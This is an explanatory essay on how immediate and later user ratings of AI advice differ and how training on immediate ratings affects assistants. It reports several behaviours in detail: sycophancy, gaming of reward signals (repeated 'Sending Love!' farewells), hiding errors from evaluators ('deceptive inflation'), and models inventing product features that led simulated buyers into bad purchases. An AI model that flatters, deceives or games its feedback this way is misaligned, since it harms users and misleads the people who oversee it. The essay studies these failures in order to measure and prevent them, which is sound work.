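# How users rate AI advice when they receive it and after they act on it, and what the difference means for measuring assistant quality

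## Ratings of AI advice and when they are collected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give advice and let users rate their responses. Their developers use these ratings to compare versions of an assistant and, to varying degrees, to train new ones. Users typically rate advice during the conversation, before they act on it.

In an invented example, a woman whose relationship ended a month ago asks an assistant to write a message to her ex-partner. The draft is warm and well phrased, and she presses the thumbs-up button. She sends the message that evening. When she rereads it the next morning, she thinks it doesn't sound like her and wishes she had waited. Two days later, he asks her not to write again and blocks her number.

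She could have judged the same draft at any of three moments. When she received it, she had the text and her expectation of how things would go. After sending it, she also knew whether she stood by what she had done, but not how he would take it. Once he replied, she knew the consequences.

An *immediate rating* is a user's judgement of advice when they receive it, before they act on it or see the result. A *later rating* is their judgement of the same advice after they act on it or learn the result. The *rating gap* is one person's immediate rating of a piece of advice minus their later rating of it. If she would have given the draft five stars on the first evening and two stars after the reply, the gap is three. The gap can also be negative. If the assistant had told her to wait a week, she might have impatiently given that advice two stars at first and four stars afterwards.

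Acting on advice and learning the consequences can move a later rating in different directions. The user might have regretted the message at breakfast but been glad of it by the weekend if her ex-partner had answered kindly. Users never learn some consequences. For example, someone who turns down a job on an assistant's advice will not find out what the job would have been like.

Experiments don't always fit these moments either. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants questioned a shopping chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and then gave what the researchers call an immediate rating. Buyers learned only after rating whether the product met their requirements. It seems fair to count the rating as immediate even though it followed a decision, since the participants had learned nothing new about the quality of the advice.

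### What a rating records

According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), every response on claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the bottom, and pressing either one shares the conversation with the company. The *thumbs-up rate* is the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up and no thumbs-down. It excludes unrated conversations, and there may be a great many of those because such feedback can be sparse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by holding a finger on the response. The people who do rate are probably unusual, and Anthropic warns that people tend to flag conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so its feedback data likely contain too many of both.

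Users also choose when to react. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta developed its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it once a concrete answer arrived, typically at the end of the conversation. When the user is seeking advice, the conversation ends just before they act. Users who regret the result can come back and say so, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, notes that many of them may never return.

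Developers also collect *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one. At Meta, trained annotators compared replies for how engaging they were. Some read a finished conversation and compared candidates for its last reply, while others chatted with the AI character themselves and chose between two replies at each turn. Annotators who compared advice in these ways would not act on it. For example, an annotator who prefers one draft of a message to an ex-partner does not send it, so they never see a result that could change their mind.

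### From ratings to training

Developers cannot ask a person about each of the huge number of responses that a model produces in training. They therefore train a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and use it to score responses in their place. In the standard version, which Meta used, the preference model gives each response a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer response A to response B:

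$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the preference model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The last preference model for which Nie and colleagues give figures scored the annotators' choice higher in about 75% of pairs from finished conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats. So a preference model is an imprecise guide even to what people like on first reading, let alone what they would think a week later.

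*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people, or a preference model, score highly. The model writes responses to a prompt, and after the responses are scored, an update makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model moves towards whatever raises the score, whether or not its developers intended it.

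*Sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, can raise the score. In the invented case, a sycophantic assistant would tell the woman that writing to her ex-partner is a brave and healthy step because she plainly wants to hear that. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude pushed back and whether it kept its position when challenged. It flagged 9% of the conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that advice from several language models was more sycophantic than crowdsourced human advice.

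Sycophancy is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Han and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model partly to attract Love reactions. Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation warmly, so hearts and goodbyes were correlated in the data. When the training optimised too strongly for hearts, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

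Meta's chat characters are another example. The developers checked each new version by counting how often a preference model favoured its replies over those of the previous version. For successful versions, the figure on real users' conversations was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but in a live test it reduced engagement depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning. Engagement is itself a doubtful measure of whether anyone was better off.

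Thumbs-up ratings are not the only thing that shapes an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of reward signals with different weights, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further signal. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first public statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said part of the error was that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

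OpenAI gave no weights, but in their experiments at Meta, Han and colleagues kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted Love reactions. By 2026, Nie and colleagues had decided against training the chat characters directly on predicted thumbs-ups. This was partly because a model that predicted them favoured long answers over clarifying questions and picked up the flattery common in farewells. They used the predictions only to help select example responses for the chat model to imitate, and relied mainly on annotators' comparisons.

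Other signals don't require a human rater. To reduce sycophancy in relationship guidance, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Sharma and colleagues observe that training now goes well beyond human feedback, although they still give it a central role. An AI grader may well be less swayed by flattery than a user. But it also grades the response before anyone has acted on it, so even if it is instructed to consider the user's long-term interests, it has to predict what they will be.

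### How often people ask for advice

People ask AI assistants for personal advice often enough that the timing of ratings matters. Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced it to about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Of those conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

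*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data which suggest that up to 20% of users regularly ask language models for personal advice. This much higher figure is compatible with the 6%, which is a share of conversations rather than users. Someone who asks for help with code most days and with a troubled marriage once a month is part of the 20% but adds very little to the 6%.

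Anthropic's figures come from automated classification of one company's users, so they are a rough guide to assistants in general. They also don't cover what users do after the chat ends. A transcript can show that someone asked whether to leave a job, but usually not whether they left.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers have tried to overcome that limit with several study designs, only one of which measures a rating gap directly. People often cite the results as if they all showed the same thing.

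That design asks the same person to rate the same advice twice, once before and once after they learn the result. Liang and colleagues used it in their shopping experiment, with the same five-point scale both times. Because the person and the advice stay the same, the difference between the two ratings is the rating gap. In the invented case, the woman would rate the draft again after her ex-partner replied.

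Researchers can also compare different conversations, with and without signs that the user acted. Sharma and colleagues classified transcripts by their *disempowerment potential*, the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for *actualised disempowerment*, meaning signs, such as expressed regret, that such a distortion had occurred. Some kinds of conversation that users rate highly as a group had low thumbs-up rates where the transcript contained regret. Anthropic describes a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. Users may have changed their minds, but the ratings could differ even if nobody did. The regretted advice may have been worse from the start, or users with a complaint may have been more likely to come back and mention what they did.

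Ratings can also be compared with *benefit*, which is how much better off the advice leaves the user, by a stated measure other than the immediate rating. Liang and colleagues measured benefit as well as collecting their two ratings. A participant who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed the requirement scored −1. A participant who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. The researchers rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1 so that ratings and benefit could share a chart, but the distance between the two lines is not a rating gap, because only one line shows ratings.

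The choice of outcome matters a lot in these studies. Luettgau and colleagues had people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and rate the conversation immediately, then measured their well-being two to three weeks later. Someone could rightly find the advice useful and be no happier by then, because well-being depends on many other things. Companies often look at whether users return. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of thumbs-up ratings was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This links early ratings to later behaviour, though people may also return to an assistant because it flatters them.

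Finally, developers compare two versions of an assistant. In an *A/B test*, they randomly assign users to one version or the other and compare thumbs ratings, reactions or usage. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and measured engagement over a week. Han and colleagues found that their model with the heaviest weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. Random assignment makes this good evidence about which version users react to more warmly, but it doesn't show whether they would still feel that way after acting on the advice, because they usually rate replies as they get them. OpenAI ran this kind of test on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their response, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly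 off.

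## Why a rating given before the outcome can be wrong

When users rate advice as soon as they receive it, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and much of the information they use to predict this comes from the assistant itself. Liang and colleagues describe this problem with a mathematical model that separates the benefit a user expects from the benefit the user actually gets.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

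The model divides time into a conversation, which ends at step *k*, and a period of acting, which runs for *N* more steps. The user's utility covers only the period of acting:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

$s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t* (for example, which features a television really has), $a_t$ is what the user does, and θ is the user's preferences. The reward *r* is how good that action is in that state for someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

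Future utility depends on the true state $s_k$ and the user's state of mind $z_k$ when the conversation ends. The user's state of mind includes their beliefs and can include their mood, and it matters because it affects what they do next. $EU(s_k, z_k)$ is the average future utility given $s_k$ and $z_k$.

The user doesn't know the true state. *Foresight value* is the benefit they expect from the advice, given what they believe after the conversation:

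$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible states, and *b* is the probability that the user gives to each of them. *Hindsight value* is the benefit estimated from outcomes, independently of what the assistant told the user:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W}_k)}\big[EU(s_k, z_k)\big]$$

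The probabilities $P^W$ come from a separate model of the world, and $z^W_k$ is the information available to that model. If someone waits for the real outcome, the actual state replaces these probabilities.

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because advice is supposed to affect what people do. But in foresight value it also determines the probabilities, so an assistant can raise foresight value either by helping the user act well or by making the world look better than it is. Making the world look better raises hindsight value only if it happens to lead the user to a better action.

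### A worked purchase

Suppose a product has a 0.3 chance of meeting a buyer's need. It is worth +1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. An honest assistant tells her the chance is 0.3. She expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so she declines and gets 0. If another assistant tells her the chance is 0.9, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 and buys. The actual chance is still 0.3, so she gets −0.4 on average.

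The table adds a better product, with a true chance of 0.7.

| True chance | Stated chance | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Buys | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Buys | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Buys | +0.8 | +0.4 |

If buyers rate the conversation by what they expect to gain, the exaggeration gets a higher immediate rating than the truth for both products. But the truth leads to a better outcome for the poor product and the same outcome for the good one. Some real buyers would be grateful for an honest warning and rate it highly, which would shrink the exaggeration's advantage.

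These values can also serve as scores in the preference formula from the previous section. For the poor product, evaluators who go by expectations would choose the exaggeration over the truth 69% of the time, compared with 41% for evaluators who each see how one purchase turned out. The second figure is still high because three in ten of the misled buyers get a product that suits them.

Luck also makes individual rating gaps hard to interpret. Of the buyers who expected +0.8 from the poor product, 30% receive +1, slightly more than they expected, and 70% receive −1, so the average result is 1.2 below what they expected. Buyers who heard the truth about the good product have an average gap of zero, but 30% of them are badly disappointed too. One person's disappointment is therefore weak evidence that the advice was misleading, but an average fall across many people is much better evidence.

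Some bad advice never causes the rating to fall. If the assistant says the good product has a 0.3 chance of success, the buyer declines and misses an average gain of 0.4. She never learns what she missed, so she has no reason to change her rating.

### When simulated outcomes help

Collecting real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones to gather training data raises ethical problems. Liang and colleagues propose simulating outcomes instead. A real or simulated user acts on the advice, a language model predicts what happens next, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the prediction. If developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, what the assistant said about a product can't affect the predicted result of buying it.

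The assistant then gains nothing merely by inflating the user's expectations, even if the simulator is somewhat inaccurate. Suppose the simulator puts the poor product's chance at 0.35 instead of 0.3. Buying scores −0.3 whether the assistant said 0.6 or 0.9, and not buying scores 0, so persuading the user to buy lowers the score. In one of Liang and colleagues' training comparisons, a simulator a tenth of the size reduced users' average benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12.

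They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to look. It assumes that rewards lie between a minimum $\underline{r}$ and a maximum $\bar{r}$, and that evaluators choose the option with more benefit more often, with some random error. The consequences that an evaluator doesn't see after *N* steps can then change the comparison between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

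With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this margin is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. An evaluator who looks only a few steps ahead can therefore choose wrongly, but looking far enough ahead brings their choices arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw every consequence. The bound accounts for consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, but not for mistakes in the simulated ones.

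Those mistakes matter when they change which option scores higher. If a simulator puts the poor product's chance at 0.6, buying scores +0.2, and training will reward the assistant for talking people into it. The same happens if the simulator reads the conversation and averages the true 0.3 with the assistant's 0.9. If it uses the assistant's 0.9 unchanged, its estimate is +0.8, the same as the buyer's, and the method has no advantage left.

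Some errors do cancel in comparisons. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six language models to simulate survey respondents in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of the shared part was the same in every country, so that part cancelled in comparisons between countries. Even so, cancellation only reduced the average error in these comparisons from 0.199 to 0.166. By analogy, a simulator that overstates every product's chance by 0.2 can still rank two products correctly. But its predictions aren't a reliable guide to whether to buy at all, because not buying is worth 0 whatever the simulator predicts. Using several simulators doesn't solve this, since models that share an error will agree with each other.

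The simulation also has to reproduce how people behave. Liang and colleagues checked theirs against human participants in ten shopping scenarios. The model took the same action as people 95% of the time and matched the majority's preferred shop in all ten. But the researchers had assigned those participants a shopping requirement, and Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that assigned goals make such tests too easy. Chen took 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and had language models play the customers from the same points. Real customers who ended up not buying showed resistance in 25.1% of the sampled turns, compared with 13.5% for their simulated counterparts. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. The simulated customers didn't invent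 purchases, but they would make a pushy assistant look more persuasive than it is.

Simulated evaluators may also rate too generously. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. Evaluators in Liang and colleagues' method still read the conversation, so the assistant's charm could sway them even when they know the outcome.

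An evaluator can also learn too little about the outcome. Liang and colleagues report a failure case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them. An assistant trained with limited hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Someone who learned only that the racks were adjustable would be satisfied. The purchase scores about 0.81 on the shopping experiment's benefit measure, but the buyer would need to know about the cheaper dishwasher to see why it isn't 1.

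Finally, preferences are fixed in the model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that AI systems can change what people want, and that common training methods may reward them for doing so. If an assistant convinces a buyer that she never cared about adjustable racks, her later rating won't fall, even though she chose badly by her original preferences.

### Evaluators who see only part of what the assistant did

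Evaluators can be wrong about what the assistant has already done, as well as about what will happen later. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that when ChatGPT searches the web, users rate the answer without seeing the pages it read. The paper models an evaluator who sees only some of what happened and fills in the rest from their beliefs. RLHF then trains the assistant to make its work look as good as possible to someone with those beliefs.

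In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant that can suppress error messages is asked to install two software packages, and the evaluator reads only the log. When the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. If they think hiding is unlikely, they rate this log above one that shows an error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its errors. The researchers call this *deceptive inflation*. The evaluator overestimates this assistant's work more than they would an ideal assistant's, and scores it higher as a result.

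A suspicious evaluator can instead underrate the assistant's work. Suppose the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the evaluator concludes that the assistant skipped the job. Training can then reward the assistant for printing long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant corrects an underestimate of its work in a way that makes the work worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how much they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what comes next.

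They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the behaviour that is actually best would not have scored highest. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the evaluator, and that the evaluator doesn't know how the assistant tends to behave. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. The purchase example similarly depends on trust, because a buyer who knows that an assistant says 0.9 about everything will ignore the number.

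Training can sometimes correct for what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four small experiments with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs were known. In three of them, the correction led to the best behaviour and ordinary RLHF did not. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises this approach to modelling evaluators' beliefs.

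Deceptive inflation leads to a lower later rating only if the user discovers the hidden fact. A user will discover the failed installation when the program won't run the next day, but someone who asked for a summary of a restaurant's reviews may never learn that the assistant read just one. Overjustification gives no reason to expect a lower later rating, because the evaluator already has an accurate picture of the mediocre work.

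### Psychological causes of high immediate ratings

People can also overrate advice that contains no false statement and hides nothing, for example because it comforts them. *As Strong as We Are United*, on women with breast cancer, describes a model in which comfort and validation bring temporary relief, while help in rethinking what an event means reduces its impact more. Batenburg and Das (2014) tested both kinds of reply in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*. Participants rated the comforting replies positively, but among people who had disclosed their emotions, only replies that helped them rethink the event reduced distress. Neither kind had an effect on people who had already tried to rethink the event when disclosing it.

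Fading relief doesn't by itself predict a lower rating, because the user can't tell how they would have felt after a different reply. The rating is more likely to fall if validation encouraged them to do something that went badly, like sending the message to the ex-partner. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal topics over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group without one. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This small effect lasted throughout the study. Feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood statistically mediated it, but greater certainty did not. So the appeal of validation can last for weeks, at least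 among people who keep receiving it.

Fluent and confident wording can raise a rating by making advice seem better supported than it is. "This will suit you perfectly" may convey as much confidence as a stated probability of 0.9. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that immediate judgements rely on cues such as fluency and coherence, while later ones can take account of outcomes. If so, ratings should fall when users discover that the wording was more confident than the facts justified, but polished advice that is also correct should keep its rating.

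Their own two-week field study is consistent with that. Eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with AI and to reconsider those ratings after a related event, such as a booking. In 71 follow-ups, most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed the changes to things like checking other sources rather than to time passing. But the sample is tiny, and the study didn't vary the wording, so it can't show that fluency inflated the original ratings.

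People can mispredict how an outcome will make them feel, which can make their early ratings too high or too low. A buyer might know everything about a television and still be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* describes evidence that people overestimate how much good events, including major purchases, will please them and how much bad events will hurt. On that evidence, ratings should fall after users do something they looked forward to, and rise after they do something they dreaded. Someone who hates the idea of apologising to a friend may give a low rating to advice to apologise, then find the conversation easier than they feared.

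These errors may be small in everyday life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted how they would feel the next day and overestimated their positive feelings by only two to three points out of 100. Over a week, the error was larger for negative feelings, which people forecast at 39.7 on average and later recalled as 31.6. The wider research is also disputed. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* notes that Levine and colleagues attribute much of the apparent overestimation to how the questionnaires work. Accurate forecasts do seem to be useful. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, medical students who better predicted how strongly they would feel about their residency placement were more satisfied with it months later.

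People can also want something in the moment that they wouldn't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill it, thinking that the guest loves them, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away. Their model of online platforms gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. The expected number of items in a session, *T*, and the user's expected net benefit, *S*, are

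$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, and the user then continues even if the considered self wants to stop. The average value of an item to the considered self is $\bar{v}$, and *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The formulas hold as long as *S* is not negative, because the user stays away when it is.

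Suppose an item is worth 1.5 and the time it takes is worth 1. A user who wants six items on average and is never hooked sees six and gains 3. Another user wants five but has a 0.5 chance of being hooked each time, so they also see six on average but gain only 1.5. Their average session lengths are the same, so the platform can't tell from their behaviour which of them it is serving better.

A thumbs-up records a user's judgement, so it reflects their considered preferences more than time spent does. But the user still gives it in the moment, and someone who badly wants to text an ex-partner is likely to approve of a reply that helps them do it. When an impulse conflicts with the user's considered preferences like this, the rating is likely to fall as soon as the impulse passes, which may be the next morning, before any outcome is known. If the user is just as upset when they rate the advice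 again, the rating may not fall.

People can distinguish between what an advice seeker would want now and what would help in the longer term when researchers ask about them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), 159 people with experience of giving advice ranked replies by each criterion. A model trained to vary between comforting, challenging and practical replies beat the original in 49.5% of rankings for immediate preference and 56.3% for longer-term help. The raters also thought the new model's replies were potentially more harmful. They were predicting what would help strangers, and nobody measured whether the replies actually helped.

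Advice that people dislike isn't necessarily good for them. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, models trained to imitate human replies from Reddit challenged people more, but often cynically. Raters preferred these models to the original in only about a quarter of rankings, both for immediate preference and for longer-term help.

### Whether comfort counts as a benefit

One objection is that feeling better on receiving advice is itself a benefit. Liang and colleagues count utility only after the conversation ends, so comfort during it has no value in their model unless it affects what comes later. That seems wrong for someone lying awake the night before biopsy results. They have nothing to decide, and a few hours of relief may be most of the good any reply could do. Even mistaken optimism might help. *Biased Affective Forecasting* proposes that inaccurate predictions of one's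 feelings may support resilience and well-being.

Comfort belongs in the total, as the objection says, but an immediate rating can still measure that total wrongly. Suppose the exaggeration about the poor product also gives the buyer extra pleasure worth *c*. It then leaves her with *c* − 0.4 on average, against 0 for the truth, so it is better for her only if *c* is more than 0.4. An immediate rating that combines her pleasure with her expectations would be *c* + 0.8, against 0 for the truth, so she would rate the exaggeration higher however small the pleasure is. At *c* = 0.1, the exaggeration leaves her 0.3 worse off than the truth would, but she rates it 0.9 higher.

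A high rating doesn't show that the comfort worked, either. Participants in Batenburg and Das's experiment liked the comforting replies, but those replies reduced their distress no more than getting no reply did. Comfort may also have effects that users don't consider when they rate it. In two experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked about this immediately afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted. Whether this shift is harmful depends on who else the person could have talked to.

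An assistant can often be both kind and honest, so its reply should usually be compared with the most comforting reply that is also true. Kumar and colleagues similarly distinguish comfort that helps people make their own decisions from comfort that goes along with unsupported claims. For the person awaiting biopsy results, an honest reply might acknowledge how hard the waiting is without promising good news. If they rate it highly because it helped them get to sleep, there is little reason to discount the rating, even if the results are bad.

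## Models trained on immediate ratings

If users give higher immediate ratings to exaggeration than to the truth, training on those ratings should teach an assistant to exaggerate. Researchers have tested this by training small language models to win approval and then checking whether their answers became more useful. In most of these experiments, another language model played the user.

### Shopping, restaurant and course advice

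Liang and colleagues built three imaginary services: an online shop, a restaurant guide and an online course platform. In each conversation, a user chose between three options, such as three televisions, that differed in price and eight features. Only the assistant could see a table of the features, so the user had to ask about them. The table sometimes left a feature unspecified, in which case the honest answer was that the assistant didn't know.

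The researchers used Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as a simulated user. They gave the simulated user a requirement, such as 8K resolution. It talked to the assistants of two rival shops and picked the one whose service it found more satisfactory. For each service, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the trained assistants on another 1,200 scenarios.

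The researchers measured benefit as they had with human shoppers, giving −1 for choosing an unsuitable option, 0 for choosing nothing and 1 for choosing the cheapest suitable option. The simulated user also rated its satisfaction out of 5, which they again rescaled to between −1 and 1.

They used two main training methods. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the assistant keeps writing new responses and a preference model scores them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) has no separate preference model. It works from the recorded pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Both methods try to maximise the same quantity:

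$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is a response and *r* is its score. The assistant in training is π, and the assistant before training is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second term discourages responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely have given, and β sets how strongly.

An assistant that fully maximised *J* would multiply the original odds of one response over another by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. Suppose the original assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution in one conversation out of ten, the false claim scores one point more than the truth, and β is 0.5. Training would then raise the share of false claims from 10% to 45%. If the truth scored one point more, the share would fall to 1.5%. The formula doesn't include what happens to the user afterwards, so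 outcomes can affect training only through the scores.

When the simulated user gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training and benefit fell sharply. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97, or about 4.9 out of 5, and an average benefit of −0.71. No decision can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Benefit fell somewhat less with DPO, which ended with a satisfaction of 0.95 and a benefit of −0.51. One plausible reason is that PPO lets the assistant keep searching for responses that score well, while DPO only learns from existing pairs of responses.

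In one transcript, a customer needed an 8K television and the shop had none. The assistant said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, and the customer bought the cheaper of those two. In another, the table didn't give one television's resolution, and the assistant recommended that television as the cheapest 8K model. Liang and colleagues call this pattern *positive illusion*, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out or plays down bad ones. Llama-3-8B behaved the same way in the shop and when the researchers trained it to recommend restaurants and courses.

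The design made deception easy because the simulated customers couldn't read a product page, ask anyone else or remember being misled last time. Real shoppers can do all of these, and a shopper who catches the lie during the conversation will give the assistant a low immediate rating. So the experiment is good evidence about what training on immediate feedback does when users can't check the assistant's claims, but −0.71 isn't an estimate of the harm a real shopping assistant would do.

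### Training on simulated outcomes

To fix the problem, Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes. In hindsight training, the customer first decides whether to buy and learns how each decision turned out, and only then says which shop gave better service. The assistant trains on these comparisons with the same methods as before.

In the example of the shop with no 8K television, if one assistant claims the shop has two and another admits it has none, a customer who rates them immediately will probably prefer the first. After buying a television and learning that it is only 4K, the customer will probably prefer the second. Delaying the rating therefore raises the honest answer's score, even though nobody has told the assistant to be honest.

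The researchers tested two levels of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, customers learned only about the option they had chosen, which is closer to what happens in real life. With *oracle hindsight*, they also learned about the options they had passed over. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the simulated user judged | Satisfaction | Benefit |
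|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | After full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Training with hindsight made the average benefit positive under both methods but lowered satisfaction to between 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5, so a developer who compared these assistants by satisfaction alone would release the harmful ones. Satisfaction may have fallen because an honest assistant has to disappoint customers when the shop has nothing suitable.

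Hindsight training turned a harmful assistant into a mildly useful one, but a benefit of 0.18 is still low. As a rough comparison, perfectly advised customers would average about 0.70 if each feature were equally likely to be present, absent or unspecified, because at least one of the three options would be suitable in about 70% of scenarios.

In Liang and colleagues' DPO runs, full information raised the benefit only slightly over partial information, from 0.18 to 0.23. That is encouraging, because real users usually learn only about the option they took. The smaller simulator worked nearly as well and was the assistant's own model, so a developer could in principle use the method without access to a stronger one.

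But outcomes in this shop are unusually easy to simulate, because the product table usually shows whether a television has 8K resolution. In an early description of the method, the system gives the customer the true answer. A simulator for the message to the ex-partner would have to predict how a particular man will react to a particular text, and there is no table to look that up in. The experiments show that hindsight feedback works when the simulated outcomes are mostly right, but they don't show how well anyone can simulate the outcomes of personal advice.

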